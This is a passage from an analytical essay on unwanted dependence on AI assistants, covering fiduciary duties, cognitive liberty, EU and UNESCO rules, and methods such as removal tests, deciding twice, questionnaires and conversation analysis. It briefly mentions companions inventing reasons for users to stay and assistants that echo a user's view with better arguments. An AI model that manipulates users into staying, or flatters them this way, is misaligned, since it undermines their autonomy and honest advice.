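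Bhattacharjee and colleagues build on the legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal to treat online platforms as "information fiduciaries". They did not write this for chatbots, but the duties would cover several of the problems in the cases if applied to assistants and companions. A duty of loyalty would stop a companion from inventing reasons for its user to stay, and a duty of care would require a provider to give notice before withdrawing a model. A duty of confidentiality would make it much harder to auction old conversations.

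Fiduciary duties are also compatible with a right to leave. A client can normally dismiss her lawyer and ask for her file, but she still needs the lawyer's duty of loyalty because she may be unable to tell whether the lawyer is loyal until it is too late. Users may have the same problem with an AI provider, particularly if the company that sells the assistant also builds the guardian that watches it. Republican theorists would add that someone who relies on another party's loyalty, without the power to leave or hold that party to account, is in much the same position as the slave with the kind master.

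### Cognitive liberty

Cognitive liberty, a person's claim to control her own mind, is the nearest thing to an established moral basis for a right to disengage. *Minding Rights* (Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues, 2023) reviews several definitions. Bublitz defines it as mental self-determination, including both the freedom to change one's mental states with neurotechnology and the freedom to refuse. The legal scholar Nita Farahany defines it as "the right to self-determination over our brains and mental experiences" and intends it for the digital age in general, so her definition extends more easily to a chatbot.

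If people may refuse to let a technology alter their minds, it would be odd for them to lose that freedom by agreeing once. Cognitive liberty therefore fits the office manager's case better than the right to mental integrity, because she agreed to use the assistant and it may not have harmed her, but she can still want her thinking to be her own from now on.

Cognitive liberty protects a user's choice to continue as well as the choice to disengage, without favoring either. Bye and Kuhlmann rely on it to argue against disrupting systems that people think with. They are entitled to do so because the freedom to alter one's own mind includes the freedom to keep altering it.

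It is less clear what other people must do to make the choice possible. Ienca and Andorno divide cognitive liberty into a negative side, freedom from obstacles and coercion, and a positive side, the ability to take control of one's mental life. The negative side would count against a provider that hides the cancel button. Giving the office manager time to relearn her job would require the positive side, and positive rights raise the question of who pays. Farahany also holds that cognitive liberty is not absolute and that we have to balance it against the burdens it places on society, which here include delays for tenants who need their letters answered.

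Legal scholars disagree about whether cognitive liberty needs a new right. Some think existing human rights are too narrow, others that courts could reinterpret them, and a few that they already suffice. Andrea Lavazza thinks freedom of thought can protect cognitive liberty, but Ienca replies that this freedom was mainly concerned with conscience and religion. The inner part of freedom of thought, the freedom to hold and change one's own thoughts, is absolute in human rights law, which means nothing can justify a violation. That suits a ban on state indoctrination but would be too strict for disputes over notice periods and deadlines, where both sides may have reasonable claims.

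### What official texts provide today

Participants in medical research have the clearest right to stop. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, they may withdraw their consent at any time without reprisal. This right would have let Galvin leave the NeuroVista trial, but it did not entitle Leggett to keep a working device. It also applies only to research, so it does not cover customers who use a commercial assistant.

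The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Before asking for consent, they must tell people that they can withdraw it. But this applies only to consent to the use of personal data, and withdrawing it does not make earlier uses unlawful. If a company processes the office manager's data because it needs the data to fulfil a contract, rather than because she consented, she has no consent to withdraw.

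Under Article 20, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Right to data portability*, a person can obtain the data she has provided in a commonly used, machine-readable format and pass it to another company, or have it sent there directly where technically feasible. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 20* lists further conditions, including that the processing is automated and based on consent or a contract. The right would probably cover the office manager's messages and uploaded files, but probably not the assistant's inferences about her from them, since she did not provide those. She might miss those inferences most when using a new assistant.

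The EU's Data Act adds rules on switching between providers of cloud software. Mondaq's *Managing SaaS Contracts Under the EU Data Act* explains that customers must be able to cancel with no more than two months' notice, and then have up to 30 days to move their data. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching, but they can still charge early termination penalties that they disclosed beforehand (DLA Piper, 2025). The old provider must help with the move but need not rebuild its service at the new one (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Mondaq's guide is for companies that sell software to other businesses, so an EU charity that bought its assistant on a business contract would have a better claim to these protections than someone with a private companion app.

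The Recommendation that UNESCO's 194 member states adopted in November 2025 comes closest to a right to disengage. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* reports that individuals should be able to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology, and states should prohibit direct or indirect pressure to use it for enhancement. The national commissions' summary adds that workers should opt in individually and be able to opt out at any time, that consumer devices should have simple opt-out features, and that schools need oversight to address dependency and de-skilling.

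However, the Recommendation is not binding. UN News (2025) describes it as guidance that can form the basis of national policies. It covers neurotechnology and data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements and heart rate, but a text chatbot is not neurotechnology. If the charity gave the office manager a headband that monitored her attention, UNESCO would want her to be free to take it off. The Recommendation gives her no similar freedom from the assistant she uses to plan her day, although the assistant may influence her thinking far more.

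Laws written specifically for AI mostly address other problems. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reviews legislation on AI-driven decisions in banking, medicine, employment and education, and finds that it gives people the right to contest them. From January 2027, consumers in Colorado will be able to request human review of an adverse outcome where this is commercially reasonable. *The Law of Stop* considers this the right design for such cases, because a person refused a loan wants the bank to reconsider and has no interest in halting the model. None of these laws requires a way to stop the system. The new state rules on companion chatbots do address attempts to leave, but mainly for minors.

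None of these texts creates a general right to disengage from AI. In the EU, the office manager could take much of her data with her, and perhaps switch providers without a fee. She may most need her employer to accept slower letters for three months while she relearns to write them alone, but she could not use any of these texts to require that.

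## How to detect unwanted dependence

Before the office manager asks her employer to accept slower letters for three months, she needs to know whether she has a problem that those months would solve. She can't find out by counting her hours with the assistant, because people can depend heavily on an aid without the dependence being unwanted. Someone who wears glasses all day can't read a menu without them and doesn't mind. Most people who write things down would cope badly if they had to memorise everything instead.

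A lost skill is not enough by itself to show unwanted dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The paper does not consider her less able to live by her own values. It treats a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to her or to act on that judgment.

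### Four criteria

The first test is whether the office manager would still choose to work this way if she knew how much slower she had become at writing letters and what else she could use. Her informed endorsement counts for a lot, but it counts for less if she can't tell how the assistant affects her decisions. She may know that it drafts her letters without noticing that it also determines which tenant she thinks about first.

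The other two criteria are whether she is able to stop using the assistant and what she would lose by stopping, such as income, free time or company. She is able to stop if she keeps to a decision to put it away for a day.

Doing much worse without an AI assistant, or finding it hard to stop using one, points to unwanted dependence only if the person wants to stop, or would want to if she were better informed. People who wear glasses see much worse without them, but that alone doesn't make their dependence unwanted. Someone who has never tried to go without an assistant may not know how well she would manage or how hard she would find it to stop, so asking her is only a first step.

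### The removal test

The removal test measures one part of the cost of stopping:

*Loss of capability = unaided score of people who never had AI − unaided score of former users*

In Liu and colleagues' first experiment with fractions, people who had never had the assistant solved 74% of the final problems, while those who had just lost it solved 57%, a difference of 17 percentage points. In the second experiment, the figures were 77% and 71%, a difference of 6 points. The second result is more reliable because the way the researchers excluded participants exaggerated the first. There were three final problems, so a difference of 6 points means about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people.

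A former user will notice a larger drop than this, because she has also lost the help itself. That is a separate quantity:

*Benefit forgone = score with AI − unaided score of people who never had AI*

Nobody had AI for the final problems, so the experiments did not measure the score with AI. But the researchers had given the assistant the solutions to the earlier problems. If they had done the same for the last three, someone who copied its answers could have solved them all. On that assumption, the benefit forgone in the second experiment would be 1.00 − 0.77 = 0.23, and a former user's whole drop would be 1.00 − 0.71 = 0.29. Only about a fifth of that drop would be lost capability. The rest would be the benefit anyone forgoes by working without an assistant that has the solutions.

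The office manager could easily mistake the loss of the assistant's speed for a loss of her own skill. If her letters take twice as long during a week without the assistant, much of the extra time may be time she also needed before she started using it. Practice might restore a lost skill, but it will not make her as fast as the software.

Neither experiment provides a way to diagnose an individual, because scores varied far more within each group than between the groups. In the second experiment, the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, was 0.36 for former users and 0.32 for the control group. If the scores had followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen former user would have done worse than a randomly chosen control participant about 56% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Someone who solved two of the three problems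 could easily have come from either group.

A person's own earlier score would help, because it accounts for her initial ability. In the second experiment, people who used the assistant mainly to get answers scored 0.11 lower at the end than on the pretest, while the control group scored 0.01 higher. Subtracting the control group's change, to allow for practice and differences between the tests, leaves a loss of 0.12, though the assistant may not have caused all of it.

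Even with a baseline, three problems are too few to judge one person. The smallest possible change in a person's score was one problem, or 33 percentage points, almost three times the average loss. By a rough calculation, that person would have to attempt about a hundred problems before using AI and another hundred afterwards for a fall of 12 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

Few people test themselves before they start using an assistant, but their old work can serve as a crude baseline. An office manager who still has letters she wrote to the council three years ago, before she had an assistant, could write several new ones without it, remove the dates, mix them with the old ones and ask a colleague to rank them. She probably kept her better letters, so the comparison could exaggerate any decline. It also would not show whether she minds the decline.

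### Deciding twice

A test of skill cannot detect a change in what someone wants. To detect that, we can adapt the check that Meier and D'Sa designed for patients with a stimulator, who make the same decision with it on and again with it off.

Suppose a large housing association offers the office manager a job. It pays £6,000 a year more, but she would have to commute for an hour each way and leave tenants she has known for years. Before mentioning the offer to the assistant, she decides alone to decline it, mainly because of the tenants. She writes down her choice, her reasons in order of importance, what would change her mind, and how sure she is, which she puts at 65 out of 100.

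A few days later, she talks the offer over with the assistant, decides again and writes down the same things. She should switch off its memory for this conversation and not reveal her first answer, because an assistant that tends to agree with its user might repeat her view with better arguments. This time she decides to accept, with a confidence of 80.

She then puts the assistant away and compares the two pages. The assistant may have pointed out a pension contribution worth £4,000 a year that she had overlooked. She can check this in the contract, and if it is right, her second answer may be the better one. If she learned no new facts but "career growth" has replaced the tenants at the top of her list, her priorities have shifted. She could wait a week and see whether the new order still seems right when she explains it to a friend. It would be more worrying if she could not reconstruct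 the argument and remembered only that it had been convincing, because she would be taking the job on the assistant's authority.

Nobody seems to have tested this procedure with AI users. One advantage over the clinical version is that the AI's influence comes in words, so the office manager can reread the conversation and show it to someone else. A patient cannot inspect what the current contributed to her reasoning.

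The order of the two decisions is a bigger problem for the office manager than for patients. Doctors can begin with the stimulator on or off, but she has to decide alone first, because no washout period will make her forget the assistant's arguments. If she then changes her mind with the assistant's help, it may be just because she had a few more days to think.

Researchers could separate these effects by having people decide once alone and then randomly assigning them to decide again alone, with a friend or with an assistant. If 15% changed their minds alone and 35% did so with the assistant, the assistant would account for about 20 of those 35 percentage points. The office manager can't randomise a single job offer, but she could make some smaller decisions twice without AI and see how often she changes her mind.

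As with patients, a matching second answer may only mean that the office manager is sticking to her first, especially since she wrote it down. She has also used the assistant for two years, so she may have absorbed some of its priorities before she wrote the first page.

Good advice is also supposed to change people's minds, so the office manager still has to judge whether she welcomes any influence the check detects. She would learn more by checking a series of decisions. If the assistant moved her towards the cautious option in eleven cases out of twelve, she would see a pattern that she could not have seen from the job offer alone.

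### Questionnaires about dependence

Psychologists have recently produced several questionnaires about AI, which take only a few minutes to complete. Many adapt earlier measures of internet or gaming addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, doubt that "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) summarise the objection that intensive use should not count as a disorder without clear evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and trouble functioning.

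Some of the new questionnaires measure these things only partly, and their scores tend to rise with the amount of use. The table compares a scale of problematic use that Suh and colleagues adapted, the Spanish version of the LLM-D12, a 12-item questionnaire, and a single question that Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked young adults for *Always Want to Use it for Everything*.

| Measure | What people rate | Link with frequency of use | Includes failed attempts to stop? |
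|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic use (114 US adults) | Preoccupation, interference with tasks and sleep, hiding one's use | Correlation of 0.44 | No |
| LLM-D12, six items on practical reliance (386 people) | Confidence and unease when deciding without AI | Average of 18.0 for use several times a day, 13.5 for less than daily use | No |
| Self-rated dependence (290 US adults aged 18 to 25) | Whether they feel dependent | Correlation of 0.53 | No |

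Suh and colleagues define problematic use as engagement that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with the rest of her life. This fits the criteria about stopping fairly well. But they left out two items from the original scale because another questionnaire in the same survey had similar items. One was about anxiety when the AI is unavailable, and the other was about failed attempts to cut down. These two items come closest to measuring unwanted dependence, so the main score omits the most relevant evidence.

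Their study still gives a good reason not to rely on frequency. Problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (0.69) than with frequency. Squaring the correlations shows that problematic use shares about 48% of its variation with emotional use and 19% with frequency. Part of the stronger link comes from the wording, since the original scale includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of a problem. Only seven of the 114 participants scored above the midpoint, so the results mostly describe differences between people who had little difficulty.

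The LLM-D12 has six items about practical reliance, such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions", and six about treating the AI as a companion. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) reports that answers to the items within each half tend to rise and fall together, and that the two halves measure different things. One standard measure of how well this two-part structure fits the answers was poor, though others were acceptable. In *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026), Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues dropped one item and got a better fit. They also gave 55 people the questionnaire again after a week and found the scores reasonably stable.

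This work is useful, but the scale it validates measures reliance whether or not the user wants it. None of the twelve items is about wanting to stop. A contented user could agree that she feels "much more rewarded and pleased" when she completes tasks with AI. Both teams compared the scores with internet addiction, trust in the AI and attitudes towards it, but not with what happened when people tried to give it up. In the Spanish study, people who trusted their AI more scored higher on both halves of the scale. Even participants who used AI several times a day scored below the midpoint of 21 for practical reliance, although the researchers had selected people for regular use or a feeling of dependence.

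Other questionnaires come closer to measuring particular criteria. *Generative artificial intelligence dependency* (Goh, 2025) develops a scale that covers preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) describes a 20-item scale about who stays in control of the ideas when students write with AI and how critically students check the output. This scale bears on awareness of influence and does not treat more use as worse, but a structured panel of experts has not yet reviewed its items.

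Milton and colleagues' results give reason for caution about both questionnaires and plain self-description. Of their 290 participants, 74 said they felt dependent on AI chatbots, yet on average these 74 disagreed with the items on existing dependence scales. Milton and colleagues conclude that scales modelled on addiction miss what dependence on AI is like. Their participants wrote about constant use, pressure to be efficient and handing over their thinking to AI. One could not begin a project without brainstorming with AI, and another felt unable to make a decision before talking to a chatbot.

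But people may also use the word "dependent" loosely. To Vima's *Could it be that we aren't as addicted to social media as we think* describes a study of 824 adults' Instagram use. When researchers hinted that frequent use might be an addiction, most participants readily came to see themselves as addicted, many without any real symptoms. Both explanations are probably partly right, and a single question about feeling dependent cannot distinguish between them.

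The office manager would learn more from a few direct questions than from the scales. Has she tried to use the assistant less in the past three months, and if so, what happened? If her job were safe, would she want to stop? What did she last decide without it? These questions are no better validated than the scales, but her answers would bear on whether her dependence is unwanted.

### Signs in the conversations

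Companies can also look for dependence in what people write to an assistant, rather than relying on what they remember. Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, used Claude models to analyse 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the rest. One scale, "reliance and dependency", ran from none to severe, where mild meant habitual checking and severe meant that the user could not function without the AI.

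In one group of severe cases, users asked whether to shower or eat first, worried about running out of messages, and kept returning after saying they would act on their own. Such returns are good evidence that a person finds it hard to stop, and a count of messages would not reveal them.

Sharma and colleagues were mainly looking for conversations that could lead people to false beliefs, value judgments that were not their own, or actions at odds with their values. They found severe potential for each of these in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Such potential was more common where people relied more on the AI, but the study did not count reliance as a harm in itself, which is right, given the example of GPS.

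More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for every conversation that people had not rated "severe." The filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of any kind.

The larger limitation is that each rating came from a single conversation. If the office manager opens a new chat for every letter, each will look like ordinary office work, and none will show whether she could have written the letter herself. Regret is just as hard to detect. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. Some had sent messages drafted by the AI and later told it things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues treat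 the 0.018% as a lower bound, because many people who regret following advice never return to tell the assistant.

User ratings would be a worse guide. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that looked for dependence among its dissatisfied customers would therefore miss many cases.

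This kind of analysis is best suited to tracking large numbers of users, for example to see whether signs of distress become more common after a new model comes out. Using it to diagnose individuals would give a company a list of the customers least able to leave, which it could use to help them or to raise their prices.

Gutoreva and colleagues suggest a more mathematical measure. They propose, in a single sentence and without testing it, that researchers could measure how tightly a person and an AI are coupled by the mutual information between their decisions over time. Mutual information is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the human's decision *H* and the AI's recommendation *A*, it is

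*I*(*H*; *A*) = Σ *p*(*h*, *a*) log₂ [*p*(*h*, *a*) / (*p*(*h*) *p*(*a*))]

where *p*(*h*, *a*) is how often a particular decision and recommendation occur together, *p*(*h*) and *p*(*a*) are how often each occurs at all, and the sum covers every combination. Suppose the office manager approves half of all repair requests and the assistant recommends approving half. If her decisions always match its recommendations, the mutual information is 1 bit per decision. If they match 90% of the time, it is about 0.53 bits, and if they match only half the time, as they would by chance, it is 0.

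A high value does not show that she follows the assistant, because two competent people who read the same request about a broken boiler will usually agree without consulting each other. The formula is also symmetrical, so the result is the same if the assistant has learned to predict her. The value would be 1 bit even if she always did the opposite of what the assistant recommended.

A better version would record her decision before she sees the recommendation, then measure how much her final decision depends on the recommendation, controlling for her first decision. This would in effect repeat the two-state check hundreds of times. It could show how strongly the assistant affects her routine decisions, but not whether she objects to that influence. A good doctor's advice also strongly affects what patients do, and they may not object.

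### What other people notice

Someone close to the user may see signs of dependence that neither the user nor the software company can. Some of Milton and colleagues' participants described people they considered dependent. One had a friend who paused in every conversation to look things up with AI. Another knew a parent who had asked a chatbot when the children should get up and go to bed, and thought this meant the parent was struggling.

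The friend's pauses are an observation, but the parent's struggle is an interpretation, since parents have always taken such questions to books and grandparents. Another participant hated receiving messages that friends had written with AI, and that annoyance may make them quick to call a friend dependent. The relatives of patients with brain stimulators showed a similar mix of insight and self-interest. Milton and colleagues did not pair these observers with the people they described, so we cannot tell how often the two would have agreed.

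The office manager could learn more from a colleague or her sister by asking about particular events, such as "When did you last see me settle something without checking?", than by asking "Am I addicted?" It would help to choose someone who knew her before she had the assistant and does not much care whether she keeps it, which may rule out the sister who wanted her to move. Even a fair observer will miss what she does alone at night, and friends who use the same assistant may not notice habits they share. Asking them should remain her choice, since an employer who questioned colleagues behind her back would be monitoring her.

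### A planned week without AI

A planned break is the most direct test of whether the office manager can stop using the assistant and how hard stopping is for her. She could choose an ordinary working week and write down beforehand what she expects to find hard. She would also have to block the AI features in her search engine and email so that she didn't just switch to another assistant. Each day she would note which tasks took longer, which she could not do at all, and when and why she wanted to go back to the assistant. If she resumed early, she would record whether a tenant's emergency or an urge to check had prompted it.

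In her notes, she should distinguish work that is slow on Monday but faster by Friday from work she cannot start at all. Comparing the two days would also show whether her unease fades. A week is too short to relearn much, so a bad result does not predict how she would manage after three months.

Distress during the break does not show that a person's dependence is unwanted. The Amsterdam patients with OCD felt much worse after a week without stimulation, but this was no evidence that they wanted to be rid of it. A person who finds it easier to think in conversation with an AI may also have a miserable week and reasonably conclude that the assistant is worth keeping. A pleasant week can mislead too, if it was a quiet one or if she put off every difficult task until the assistant came back. At the end of the break, she should ask herself what she wants to resume, and a month later she should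 check whether she has kept to that decision.

Nobody seems to have established how well such breaks identify unwanted dependence, and they are unsuitable for some people. Someone who relies on a chatbot to get through suicidal moods should not stop abruptly to test her dependence, and should involve a clinician or another person she trusts before cutting down. An employee who takes a break without her manager's agreement may learn only that her targets were set for someone using AI.

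### Combining the methods

Each of these methods would misjudge some people. The office manager may be content and score low on a dependence scale, but be unable to write a grant application without AI. A removal test or a planned week without it could reveal this, but the dependence would be unwanted only if she knew about it and objected. A companion user may do her job as well as ever but fail every time she tries to delete the app. A test of skill would miss her, but a direct question about failed attempts would probably identify her. A neurodivergent user who talks to an AI all day, and would choose to do so again with full knowledge, might have no unwanted dependence even if her questionnaire answers and transcripts look alarming and her relatives are worried.

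The most defensible approach at present is to ask the direct questions first and then, if it is safe, plan a week without AI. The office manager should compare that week's work with her earlier work where she can. If she is worried about her judgment as well as her skills, she should also decide a few important matters twice and ask someone who knows her to read her reasons. Questionnaires and analyses of conversations are more useful for research, and for prompting someone to look more closely, than for drawing conclusions about her.

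Once a user has seen the results, she still has to judge for herself whether her dependence is unwanted. No combination of scores replaces that judgment, and no validated threshold exists at which someone else should make it for her. The method is weakest for a user whose values have shifted so gradually that she approves of the change and nobody around her has noticed it. The best protection against this is an early record. Before she comes to rely on an assistant, a new user would do well to write a few letters and work through a few decisions on paper by herself, and keep the pages.
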